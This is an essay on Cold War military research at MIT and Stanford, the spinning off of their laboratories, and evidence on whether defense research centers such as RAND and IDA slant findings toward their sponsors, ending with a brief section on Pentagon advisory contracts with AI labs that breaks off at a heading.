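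During the Second World War, MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar, grew to nearly 4,000 people and treated all its work as secret. MIT dismantled it soon after the war, and James Killian, who became MIT's president in 1948, was reluctant to start another. But in 1950 the Air Force asked for help with air defense. According to *In the Public Interest* (2002), an MIT faculty report on secrecy in research, MIT was responding to national need and also expected a new laboratory to help the region's small electronics industry. It built Lincoln Laboratory near an airfield outside Boston, partly because Killian didn't want secret research on campus. MITRE later originated at Lincoln.

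The Instrumentation Laboratory began more casually in the 1930s, when Charles Stark Draper started building aircraft instruments at MIT. He became the leading developer of inertial guidance, which lets a missile steer itself without radio signals that an enemy could jam. At the height of the Apollo program, the laboratory had more than 2,000 employees, half of them on NASA contracts, according to its own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). The laboratory designed the system that guided astronauts to the moon and the guidance for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

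Stanford founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do research for companies in the western states. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, writes that these clients didn't pay enough to cover SRI's costs, and Stanford had to advance it about $600,000. A new director sought military contracts, and within a few years SRI's revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, slightly more than RAND did.

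By then the laboratories were very large compared with the universities that owned them. SRI had 1,500 professional staff in 1968, while Stanford had 1,000 faculty members. The Instrumentation and Lincoln laboratories accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to *Universities*, a Time article from that fall.

### Secrecy, the war and academic freedom

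Universities normally expect scholars to publish their work so that others can check it, which secrecy prevents. Howard Johnson, MIT's president in 1969, recalled that in his early days there he was surprised to learn that some students' theses were classified.

The Vietnam War made the objection much more urgent. SRI studied counterinsurgency in Thailand and worked on chemical weapons. Lincoln Laboratory had developed a radar that could detect Viet Cong soldiers through jungle foliage. The Instrumentation Laboratory's guidance system would let one Poseidon missile carry several warheads, and critics thought this would speed up the arms race. More moderate critics said the laboratories were taking talent away from problems such as housing and pollution.

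Defenders of classified research also appealed to academic freedom. At Stanford, Frederick Terman, who had built up its engineering research with military money, argued that professors should be free to do secret work. He pointed out that Harvard had banned such work but let professors do it as consultants or through joint programs with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he said. According to Draper Laboratory's online history, Charles Draper made a similar case to MIT and wanted his laboratory to remain part of the university.

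Student protesters replied that academic freedom already had moral limits. Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University* reproduces research guidelines that they printed in an occupied Stanford laboratory in April 1969. The students argued that universities didn't let researchers endanger human subjects, so they could also refuse research that would "destroy life or increase oppression". They thought military and corporate funding threatened free inquiry more than any rules a university might adopt, because it steered scholars toward the sponsors' questions. Historians still argue about how much military money distorted science.

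The universities also stood to lose income. Research contracts pay overhead, which helps cover the cost of buildings and administration, and MIT expected to suffer financially if it gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory.

### The Pounds panel and MIT's year of trial

On March 4, 1969, a group of MIT faculty and students stopped their research for the day to protest the military's use of science. In April, students planned a march on the Instrumentation Laboratory. Charles Draper invited some of them to lunch, and the march turned into an open-air discussion.

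Johnson rejected a demand to suspend all weapons research but appointed a review panel under William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. Its members included students, professors and employees of both laboratories. The panel held 20 formal meetings over about six months, and many members went to Washington to talk to senators and officials.

The panel assumed that MIT would keep the laboratories. In its final report that October, it recommended more civilian projects, closer ties to teaching, less secrecy and a standing committee to advise on the laboratories' work. It also wanted the laboratories to stop developing prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the recommendations.

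The panel found it harder to agree on particular projects. All its members thought Poseidon, which was well past basic research, was unsuitable for a university laboratory. But they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most expected the planes to be useful for travel between cities, while Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist and antiwar writer, thought governments would use them mainly to put down rebellions. A committee could reasonably have supported either view, because the laboratory would not control how anyone used the planes.

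The Executive Committee of MIT's governing board then adopted a rule that was easier to apply, barring new work on systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". Johnson made the 1969–70 academic year a trial period, and a committee led by the chemist John Sheehan, known as the Morals Committee, began to review every research proposal from the two laboratories. In November protesters tried to block the Instrumentation Laboratory, and police cleared the streets.

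Charles Draper lost his post as director, which MIT described as a retirement. He told *The New York Times*, "I was fired." He had said he didn't mind if MIT started a laboratory for urban problems, but asked "why tear down what we've already built up?" (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969).

Meanwhile, the Navy was starting work on the Trident I missile, and the laboratory considered designing the missile's guidance system essential to its own future. MIT delayed the laboratory's proposal because it doubted the work would meet the new standard. On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT would keep Lincoln Laboratory but give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which it had just renamed after Draper.

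Lincoln could follow the new rule because it mostly advanced technology that others might later turn into weapons. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed complete guidance systems, built prototypes, tested them in flight and checked the drawings that manufacturers would use. It could not limit itself to research without giving up the job the Navy was paying for. MIT's rule depended on how close a project was to production and had little to do with Vietnam, where Lincoln's jungle radar was much more directly useful than a nuclear missile on a submarine.

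MIT took three years to complete the separation. A team considered selling the laboratory to its employees through their retirement fund or making it a division of a defense contractor, but chose to set up an independent nonprofit. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, helped with the transition and later joined the laboratory's board. Robert Duffy, a retired Air Force general who had managed missile guidance programs, became the first president of the independent Draper Laboratory on July 1, 1973.

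### Stanford sells SRI to itself

In 1966 Stanford admitted that its electronics laboratories had worked for the CIA for eight years. In October 1968, after students demanded an end to military research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) too, the university appointed a 12-member committee to consider SRI's future. Most members recommended selling SRI to itself on condition that it gave up chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Some thought such conditions too vague and wanted Stanford to get the best price and spend the money well. Two student members, Bauer and Cleaver, wrote a minority report arguing that the university community should take control of SRI and redirect it.

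On April 9, 1969, before the trustees had decided, protesters began a nine-day occupation of the Applied Electronics Laboratory on campus. On April 24 the faculty senate adopted guidelines that effectively ended classified research at the university. The electronics laboratories held about $2 million in contracts that no longer qualified under them.

An analysis in the student newspaper found a "clear consensus" among students and faculty against selling SRI, according to A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*. The protesters planned to deter buyers with a *Wall Street Journal* advertisement headed "SRI is a Bad Risk". But SRI's employees had little sympathy for restrictions on their work, and many wanted to leave the university. On May 13 the trustees announced that they would separate from SRI without imposing restrictions. They said that restrictions would cripple a first-rate institute and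 that merging with it would commit Stanford to contract research on a scale unsuitable for a university.

Under the terms announced in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, the annual payment would be $580,000, and the full price would take about 43 years to pay:

$25 million ÷ (0.01 × $58 million) ≈ 43 years

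This let SRI buy its independence without first raising $25 million. It also gave Stanford a small share of the revenue from every contract, including secret military work, but no control over which contracts SRI accepted. That was a very poor outcome for the students who wanted Stanford to take responsibility for SRI's research. SRI became independent in 1970 and took the name SRI International in 1977, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford Research Institute Records*.

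### The case for conversion

Many of the protesters thought separation would be a defeat because they wanted the universities to keep the laboratories and convert them to civilian work. The Stanford guidelines warned that an independent SRI would be freer to serve the military. They also predicted a convenient division of labor in which Stanford would do basic research and SRI would take the classified projects Stanford refused, with professors as consultants.

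Chomsky wanted to keep the laboratories for a different reason. He thought that if military research took place anywhere, it should be at universities, according to Knight (2016) in *'Campus best place to keep an eye on the military'*. This view dismayed some radical students, who wanted the research to stop. Chomsky also proposed limiting the laboratories to systems "of a purely defensive and deterrent character", in a statement quoted in Weekly Worker's *An anti-militarist's moral dilemmas*.

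Conversion to civilian work mostly failed for lack of a client. The Instrumentation Laboratory had done civilian work on a huge scale for Apollo, but NASA paid for it, and the program was ending just as MIT asked the laboratory to become more civilian. Johnson said in October 1969 that MIT might not find enough money for the changes, and that it might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it couldn't (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). The Harvard Crimson's *Endurance Marks Draper Lab Protests* reports that a proposal for the laboratory to design mass transit systems failed in the early 1970s because the federal government didn't fund it.

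Radicals suspected that MIT had never meant to convert the laboratories. Sternhell (1969) reported in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* that an antiwar coalition had obtained a private memo to Johnson and said it showed the plan was "nothing but a fraud". Whatever Johnson intended, one academic year was very little time to replace the Pentagon as a client, especially while President Nixon was cutting the budget.

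A civilian client can also influence research. Bauer and Cleaver complained that oil companies had paid for much of SRI's early work on smog. The president of the utility PG&E sat on SRI's board, and an SRI scientist testified for PG&E in a dispute over pollution from one of its power plants, contradicting biologists from Stanford's own marine station. Bauer and Cleaver wrote in a hurry and were hostile to SRI, and the scientist may have been right about the plant. But if they were right to suspect that clients influenced SRI's work, switching from missile research to air pollution research would not have made SRI independent of its sponsors.

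The protesters wanted a review board that could cancel contracts. All its members would have had to accept the movement's guidelines, which banned all military research and development. The board could have protected SRI from pressure by the Pentagon or PG&E, but researchers who disagreed with the guidelines would have had to please the board.

### Other universities that left

Columbia, Cornell and Michigan also separated from laboratories that did a lot of military work. Twelve universities had helped to govern the Institute for Defense Analyses as members of the corporation, but they withdrew after protests at Columbia and Princeton. The sizes in the table are approximate.

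| Organization | Separation | Size | New owner or governors | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's Electronics Research Laboratories | 1967 | A few hundred staff | Riverside Research Institute, a new nonprofit | Radar and missile defense, and some medical research |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 1968 | 12 member universities | Its own trustees, serving as individuals | Studies for the Pentagon and codebreaking research |
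| Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | 1968–1972 | More than 1,000 staff | Calspan, a for-profit company | Military flight research and car safety tests |
| Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories | 1972–1973 | Several hundred staff | Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, a new nonprofit | Radar imaging for military and civilian agencies |

Cornell had the most trouble giving up its laboratory. It agreed to sell the laboratory to EDP Technology, but Time noted that New York's attorney general sued, arguing that Cornell had no right to sell to a profit-making business. The sale fell through, and Cornell turned the laboratory into Calspan in 1972.

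### What happened to the military work

None of these separations ended the laboratories' military research. In 1971, while Draper Laboratory still belonged to MIT, the Navy gave it responsibility for Trident I's guidance, so for about two years MIT owned a laboratory designing a weapon that MIT's own policy would have barred. The laboratory later designed guidance for the Air Force's MX missile and for Trident II. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* quotes the laboratory's annual report for 1979, which called guidance for Air Force and Navy strategic systems its "principal endeavor". Draper's president wrote in *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023) that "National security is our mission".

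The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts* gives the laboratory's later staff as about 1,400, well below the Apollo peak. But in the 1960s half its staff worked for NASA, so the military share of its work probably rose as Apollo ended.

SRI changed little in size. It had 2,600 staff and annual revenue of $70 million in the early 1970s, according to Time's *Science*, and still did highly classified work for the military. After inflation, that revenue was only about 6% higher than in 1969. When Stanford closed its Systems Techniques Laboratory, 25 of the staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts, much as the protesters had predicted in their guidelines.

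Keeping a laboratory didn't reduce its military work either. Lincoln is still part of MIT, and it had 4,500 staff and a $1 billion budget in fiscal 2024, according to the *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Pentagon wanted the research and could pay for it, whoever owned the laboratory. Anyone who wanted less military research needed to persuade Congress or the president.

Johnson had a more limited aim, which was to stop MIT from designing weapons for deployment, and in this he succeeded.

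### What changed on campus

Secret research largely left the two campuses. MIT's Center for International Studies dismantled its last room for classified files in 1972. A later MIT policy required the provost's approval for any classified project on campus, and the provost approved none from 1975 until at least 2002.

The Pentagon continued to fund open research. Around 1970, Stanford students compiled a file of about 100 Defense Department contracts at the university and compared how professors and the military officials who monitored the contracts described the work. The professors emphasized broad scientific questions, while the officials emphasized narrower uses. The Army's chief scientist told the students that whether research counts as basic depends on who is looking at it.

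The universities were also willing to defend openness against their sponsor. In 1984 the Pentagon proposed contract terms that would let its reviewers restrict publication of some unclassified findings. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House their universities would refuse such work. The Pentagon's research chief sided with them, and in 1985 the Reagan administration made it policy not to restrict unclassified fundamental research except where the law required it. Like Collbohm in 1962, the presidents threatened to walk away, but doing so would have hurt their universities much less than it would have hurt RAND.

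Professors and students could still do secret work nearby. In 1979 a third of Draper Laboratory's directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research there. In 2002 an MIT faculty committee recommended that professors who needed classified material use Draper or Lincoln, and that MIT arrange their clearances. This was close to the arrangement Terman had mocked at Harvard, although it kept secrecy out of MIT's classrooms.

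### Who watched the laboratories

The universities gave up some power to inspect the laboratories, but they had rarely used it. Time reported in 1969 that MIT's administrators had almost no control over which projects the two laboratories chose. The Pounds and Sheehan committees made the most serious attempt to examine that work, but MIT's separation from Draper Laboratory ended the effort there after about a year.

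University ownership had not done much to protect dissenters at SRI either. An editor's note to Bauer and Cleaver's report retells a 1969 story from *Look* magazine about a young physicist there. When SRI's president said at a meeting that nobody there had to do work he found morally objectionable, the physicist replied that SRI had pressured him into chemical warfare research. SRI, which Stanford still owned, fired him.

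After the separation, students who objected to Draper Laboratory's missile work could no longer ask an MIT committee to review it. Outsiders had to learn about the laboratory's work from its annual reports and whatever else it chose to publish. MIT's course catalog listed "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles" as work students could do there, while the laboratory's annual report listed Trident I and cruise missiles. Around 1980, a small peace group picketed the building every week and handed out leaflets to employees.

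Lincoln is a good test of Chomsky's belief that a university could keep a better watch on military research. In 1998 two Lincoln employees served on a five-member team that reviewed a disputed missile-defense test for the Pentagon, according to an MIT report (2006). Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, accused the team of covering up the test's failures. Because MIT ran Lincoln, he could demand that the university investigate, which would have been much harder if Lincoln had been independent. But much of the evidence was classified, and for years the Pentagon refused to let MIT's investigators see it.

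## Do the centers' findings favor their sponsors?

It is hard to tell whether federally funded centers generally favor their sponsors, because much of their work is classified or unpublished. Such secrecy also obstructed MIT's inquiry into the missile-defense test. The safeguards at RAND and elsewhere were meant to keep findings honest, but their existence alone doesn't show whether the findings are honest.

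### What a convincing test would need

A sponsor can get a flattering public record without asking analysts to change their findings. Suppose a center studies 100 weapons, half of which deserve a favorable report, and gets every answer right. If the sponsor releases 40 of the 50 favorable reports and only 10 of the 50 unfavorable ones, 80% of the published reports will be favorable. The record would look the same if the sponsor had released everything but had mostly ordered studies of weapons it expected to do well, or if the analysts had slanted their answers.

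To check for slanted answers, a researcher would need to compare studies of the same question by organizations with different funders. To check for suppressed reports, the researcher would need access to unreleased ones, which a GAO auditor with a clearance might get from the Pentagon's central archive. Questions the centers never studied are the hardest to detect, but records of the studies that analysts proposed and sponsors refused would help, if the centers kept them.

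No published study appears to have systematically tested whether the centers' findings favor their sponsors. In the RAND report *Performance Management and Assessment of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2022), Greenfield, Evans and colleagues looked for research that could help agencies oversee their centers. They found that academics and practitioners had "comparatively little to say" about relationships involving FFRDCs, and they borrowed lessons from other fields.

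Official interest in this question has been intermittent. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) listed four issues needing attention, including whether the Pentagon adequately protected its centers' objectivity. Gallo lists five main issues for Congress, including oversight, competition and mission creep, but not biased findings.

### What research on drug trials suggests

Nobody seems to have measured whether FFRDCs' findings favor their sponsors, but medical researchers have done so for drug companies. Cochrane, known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 48 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, the industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 papers and more than 8,000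 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

In the more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Favorable results were therefore only about 15% more common in the industry-funded trials, not three times as common, as the odds ratio of 2.9 might suggest. The trials with mixed funding also had some industry money, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without any.

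A difference of this size is too small to see in a handful of cases. A standard formula gives the number of studies a researcher would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of favorable results in the two groups, and 7.84 reflects the usual standard of statistical significance. With shares of 92% and 80%, n is about 127. Project AIR FORCE completed 207 projects in fiscal 2010 through 2014, so one center could supply enough reports. Finding 127 comparable studies by organizations that the Pentagon does not pay would be much harder.

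The drug research may not apply to the centers for two other reasons. Many drug trials measure similar outcomes in similar ways, while a study of bomber bases may have no equivalent. Drug companies also fund trials partly to persuade regulators and doctors to accept their products, whereas the Air Force has to use what it buys and so has more reason to want accurate findings.

Animal research offers some support for this last point. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of studies of cholesterol drugs, found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials presumably wants to know if its drug works. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions favorable to the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, although that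 difference could be due to chance.

But the Air Force also has to persuade the Secretary of Defense and Congress to support its programs. The studies it orders for that purpose resemble drug trials more than the studies it orders for its own use do.

In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, a specialist in research integrity, described research as a cycle in which a sponsor can unduly influence the choice of questions, the methods, the conduct of the study and the reporting. A drug company can also get more favorable results honestly, by testing only the drugs it expects to work.

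### The Viet Cong Motivation and Morale project

In one project, two RAND teams used some of the same interviews and reached opposite conclusions, which makes it closer to an experiment than most cases. In 1964 McNamara wanted to know who the Communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam (the Viet Cong) were and "what makes them tick", so Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell interviewed prisoners for RAND. Martini and colleagues recount the project in their reviews of Mai Elliott's history.

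Zasloff and Donnell found a disciplined movement whose members believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. They also found that American and South Vietnamese firepower was strongly linked to support for the insurgents. In December they briefed General William Westmoreland, the American commander, and then his senior staff, who objected that the Americans were the good guys. A young officer who worked with the RAND team was convinced that the staff would have stopped the study if they had known what the team would find.

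Rowen, then a Pentagon official, told the assistant secretary who had sponsored the study that they seemed to be backing the side that would lose. The assistant secretary agreed, but he had already decided that the United States had to show it was willing to fight.

Some RAND managers concluded that the work was not "actionable" enough. Guy Pauker, a political scientist there, thought the interviews could also reveal what the insurgents feared. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, made a quick trip to Vietnam that fall, skimmed the interviews and decided that the insurgents feared American air power above all. He later reported that the evidence did not show a single Vietnamese joining the insurgency "directly because of" bombing or shelling of civilians. That test was so narrow that it might have excluded a farmer who lost his house to a bomb and joined six months later, after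 a recruiter talked to him.

RAND's research budget for Vietnam rose from $100,000 to $1 million almost immediately after Gouré's first report, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Gouré regularly briefed McNamara in person.

The Air Force's money came after Gouré had reached his conclusion, so it can't have bought that conclusion. He had already pleased the Air Force with alarming reports on Soviet civil defense, and he may well have believed what he wrote about bombing. The Air Force could pay for more work by someone who already agreed with it, without having to change his mind. The most plausible worry about RAND's donors and AI policy is that they could do the same.

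Other RAND researchers who knew the interviews protested that Gouré was misreading them. RAND brought in Konrad Kellen to review the evidence, and Kellen asked Gouré whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the insurgents after being bombed. Gus Shubert, whom RAND sent to Saigon to investigate, found shabby methods and a demoralized staff. By the time RAND pulled Gouré out of Vietnam in April 1967, even Westmoreland had found Gouré's optimism a bit extreme.

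RAND's internal criticism eventually worked, but only after Gouré had spent about two years telling senior officials that bombing was succeeding. Decades later, Shubert was still angry that he had been unable to control Gouré.

Gerald Hickey, an expert on Vietnam's highland peoples, is a counterexample from the same history. He offended powerful people in the Pentagon with a 1962 report criticizing the strategic hamlet program, which moved villagers into fortified settlements, but he stayed on RAND's payroll in Vietnam longer than any other researcher.

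### Two estimates of savings on the F-22

Four decades later, two centers answered nearly the same question for the Pentagon. The Air Force wanted to buy its last 60 F-22 fighters under a single three-year contract instead of three annual ones, and it needed to show Congress that this would save money. It had originally estimated savings of $400 million to $500 million, according to *Substantiating Substantial Savings*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

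In May 2006, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) estimated the savings at $235 million. IDA researcher Richard Nelson told a Senate panel that the Air Force had been too optimistic, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway*. RAND (2007) put the savings at about $410 million, with a range of $270 million to $640 million, so even its lowest estimate was higher than IDA's.

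This doesn't mean that RAND was trying to please anyone. According to RAND's summary of the IDA study, IDA relied on a cost model from 2005, the history of other aircraft and its own judgment. Based on the Navy's F/A-18, for example, it assumed that the longer contract would save 5% of engineering labor. RAND began later, visited the manufacturers and traced 70% of its estimated savings to ones they had already identified. That part alone came to about $288 million. The rest depended on efficiencies that nobody had yet found.

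If both centers had wanted to give the Pentagon the answer it preferred, IDA would probably have come closer to the Air Force's number, as RAND did. But the comparison can't show how an organization outside the Pentagon's budget would have answered. In July 2006 testimony titled *Tactical Aircraft*, GAO, Congress's auditor, used the Air Force's estimate of $225 million in savings on 56 aircraft, which came from IDA. But GAO pointed out that this was a saving of only 2.7%, while earlier contracts of this kind had promised 13% on average. It also noted that the Air Force wanted to spend $674 million on four more planes to save an extra $10 million.

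The Pentagon's question to IDA may have helped the Air Force more than a favorable answer would have. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) reports that the Pentagon formally chose the three-year contract on December 20, 2005, more than a month before it asked IDA to study the savings. The Air Force sent its justification to Congress one day after IDA finished.

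The law set six conditions for such a contract, including a stable design and stable funding, but IDA examined only the savings. According to POGO's *Preying On The Taxpayer*, IDA attached two unsigned Pentagon documents asserting that the F-22 met all six, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, then credited IDA with that conclusion in an email. IDA gave the Air Force a disappointing savings estimate, which the Air Force used to support a decision it had already made.

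### The IDA president's board seats

The IDA study became notorious because Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and IDA's president since 2003, was also a director of two F-22 subcontractors, EDO and Tyco. EDO made the launchers that eject missiles from the plane's internal bays.

In July 2006, *The Washington Post* reported Blair's ties to EDO. He told the paper that he had been heavily involved in the savings study and that IDA had no conflict-of-interest policy for its officers. Three senators asked for an investigation. Blair left EDO's board at the end of the month, gave his EDO shares to charity in August and resigned as IDA's president on September 11. POGO's *No More Conflicts for Admiral Blair* linked his resignation to the F-22 controversy.

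The inspector general reported that November that Blair had violated IDA's conflict-of-interest standards and should have disqualified himself from all F-22 work that could affect EDO or Tyco. But the report also concluded that the violation had "no impact" on IDA's F-22 studies. Blair had joined a senior review group for the 2005 cost estimate, but the analysts remembered him giving no substantive advice. In the savings study, he only signed the order for it, received progress reports and read the result. He said he had confused the two studies when he spoke to the *Post*.

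The first conclusion is based on documents, and the second mostly on testimony from Blair and people who had worked for him. The second is still probably right, because a president trying to help an F-22 supplier is unlikely to have wanted his analysts to cut the Air Force's savings estimate roughly in half. His financial motive was also modest, since the F-22 launchers made up less than 3% of EDO's sales in 2005.

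IDA's rules did little to stop him, which is more troubling. The Pentagon had approved IDA's policy, and Blair had acknowledged it in writing. He disclosed both board seats every year. IDA's general counsel summarized the trustees' disclosures each year for the board's chairman and for Blair, who was IDA's president.

The search committee had also discussed EDO before hiring him as president, and he had agreed to stay out of studies that concerned it. In December 2005 he did withdraw from an analysis of equipment for jamming roadside bombs. But he decided without consulting anyone that he could take part in the F-22 cost estimate.

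### What a compliance audit can show

IDA's failure helps readers judge how much weight to give GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), a clean audit of the Pentagon's study centers. By then, IDA had software that checked each project's staff for ties to relevant companies. The Center for Naval Analyses locked employees out of its time-card system, which stopped their pay, until they finished their ethics training. A RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold the shares.

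This is good evidence that the centers try to keep their analysts independent of suppliers. But IDA would have passed a check of its written policies in 2005, even though its president was breaking them at the time. Such an audit also can't detect deference to the sponsor, because no one is required to disclose wanting another contract.

The Pentagon's own measures of the centers' value are even less useful for judging whether findings favor sponsors. The Air Force asks the officials who order studies from RAND to rate each project's value from 1 to 10. In a 2015 review, it highlighted 28 of Project AIR FORCE's 207 recent projects as examples of useful work, but RAND had chosen those 28. RAND would have had little reason to choose a project that embarrassed an official, even one very valuable to the country, for a list meant to help renew a contract.

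GAO also found that the Pentagon did not track whether it carried out the centers' recommendations, though Project AIR FORCE had begun to track its own in 2015. Better records would show which advice the Air Force ignored. But they would be a poor measure of candor, because a center that recommended only what its sponsor already planned to do would see all its advice followed.

### RAND's finding on the F-35

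RAND has also published conclusions that the Pentagon had reason to dislike. The Pentagon expected to save money by basing the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps versions of the F-35 on a shared design. In *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (2013), RAND concluded that the shared design had not saved money.

Nobody had built the three separate fighters, so RAND had to estimate what they would have cost. It started with figures from 2001, when full development of the F-35 began, then assumed that the separate fighters' costs would have grown at the same rate as the F-22's. On the 2001 figures, the F-35 would cost $84 over its lifetime for every $100 spent on three separate fighters. Nine years later, the comparable figure was between $137 and $165, depending on how quickly the separate fighters' operating costs would have risen.

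RAND blamed the difficulty of meeting three services' needs with one design. The compromises made development longer and more expensive. The versions also came to share fewer parts, which reduced the expected savings. RAND recommended that the Pentagon avoid joint fighters unless the services had identical, stable requirements.

The numbers depend heavily on the F-22, a single program with problems of its own. RAND tried to allow for this by choosing assumptions that favored the F-35, and still found the joint fighter more expensive under every plausible condition it tested.

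RAND may not have needed much courage to produce the study. General Donald Hoffman, who ran the Air Force's materiel command, had asked for it, and an Air Force general might not mind hearing that his service should have its own fighter. RAND also said its findings did not directly address what the Pentagon should do about the F-35. Paxson's case against the B-52 was a harder test of RAND's independence, because the Air Force badly wanted that plane. Even after the joint-fighter study, the Pentagon was still considering its next fighter for joint use, at least initially, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Expensive Joint*.

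### Which reports came out

RAND's work on Vietnam provides the best evidence of selective release. Moise, in Martini and colleagues, writes that researchers who offended the government could usually keep working, but sometimes had trouble getting RAND to release their results, even as classified reports. In 1966 David Mozingo wrote a paper that anticipated North Vietnam's ability to launch an offensive in the South. Reviewers criticized it at such length that he became convinced they didn't want it released. RAND released it after the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when the paper made RAND look farsighted.

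Stephen Hosmer had a very different experience. He predicted that the Communists would execute large numbers of people if they won. The prediction was useful to President Nixon, who was resisting calls for a quick withdrawal. Critics inside RAND thought his reasoning was deeply flawed. RAND published his report as a confidential document in April 1970. The Pentagon declassified it a month later and immediately gave it to the press, and in June a commercial publisher agreed to print it as a book.

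The Pentagon promoted Hosmer's report, but the resistance to Mozingo's paper came from RAND, so a rule limiting the Pentagon's power to withhold reports would not have helped Mozingo. Some of the criticism of his paper may also have been fair, since a correct prediction can rest on poor reasoning.

A delay in publication is not always suspicious. RAND finished its research on joint fighters in December 2011 and published it two years later. There is no sign that anyone tried to suppress it, and RAND says that such reports go through rigorous peer review.

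### Did military money distort research?

Historians of science have argued for decades about whether military sponsors steered whole fields. Hounshell traces the debate to a 1985 article by Paul Forman on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Forman argued that military money had changed the content of the research as well as the institutions that did it. Leslie extended the argument in his book on MIT and Stanford.

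Two reviewers of Leslie's book, Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger, agreed that Cold War money had made both universities grow quickly, but said Leslie had not shown that it changed the direction science would otherwise have taken. They thought the money mostly added to research already under way.

Kevles and Geiger are right that "distortion" is hard to prove, because nobody knows what physicists would have studied without the Cold War. Companies or foundations might have paid for the research instead, and they would have had their own priorities. Still, different funders would have paid for a different mix of questions, even if no particular mix was the natural one. For example, when the Instrumentation Laboratory tried to move from missiles to mass transit, it had the engineers to do the work but no client to pay for it.

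There is a similar dispute about the economy. Seymour Melman argued that military contracts drew manufacturers away from civilian markets, where they then lost ground to Japan and Germany. His critics replied that the same spending gave the United States its lead in technology. This dispute is also about what would have happened without the spending, and examples of successful or failed companies are unlikely to settle it.

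The evidence on the centers' agendas is easier to interpret because some changes to them are on record. After Zasloff and Donnell reported bad news about why the Viet Cong fought, RAND began to ask what the Viet Cong feared. The second question was legitimate and an honest analyst could have answered it well, but it was much less likely to lead to a report that the war was going badly.

### How strong the evidence is

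It is easier to show that a kind of bias has occurred than to say how common it is. The ratings below cover FFRDCs and exclude the drug research.

| Kind of bias | Evidence that it has occurred | Evidence on how common it is | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers | Moderate: Gouré's reports, though he may have been sincere | Very weak, with cases in both directions | Studies of the same question by a center and by GAO |
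| Slanted agendas | Strong: the change of question in Vietnam and the narrow F-22 study | Weak | Records of proposals that sponsors refused |
| Suppressed or selective release | Moderate: Mozingo's and Hosmer's reports | Very weak, and mostly from one war | A review of unreleased reports by someone with a clearance |

The evidence of sponsor influence is strongest for research agendas, partly because sponsors set them openly. The rules require the sponsor to approve each project before work begins, whereas a Pentagon official who altered a finding would have to hide it.

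## AI labs and their national security customers

The Pentagon buys advice from AI labs as well as software. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The labs were to build prototypes of AI tools for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. They also promised to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and to forecast the risks of future models, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on contract documents that the outlet sued to get.

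This is a clear case of impaired objectivity, because the labs stand to profit if the Pentagon adopts more AI. Subpart 9.5's conflict-of-interest rules don't automatically apply, since the awards were "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement mostly exempt from the FAR. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that independent assessments would serve the public better than companies' reports on their own products.

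She is right about the conflict, but the labs know things about their models that outsiders don't. The Pentagon also doesn't rely only on the labs' word. It and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What the labs sell

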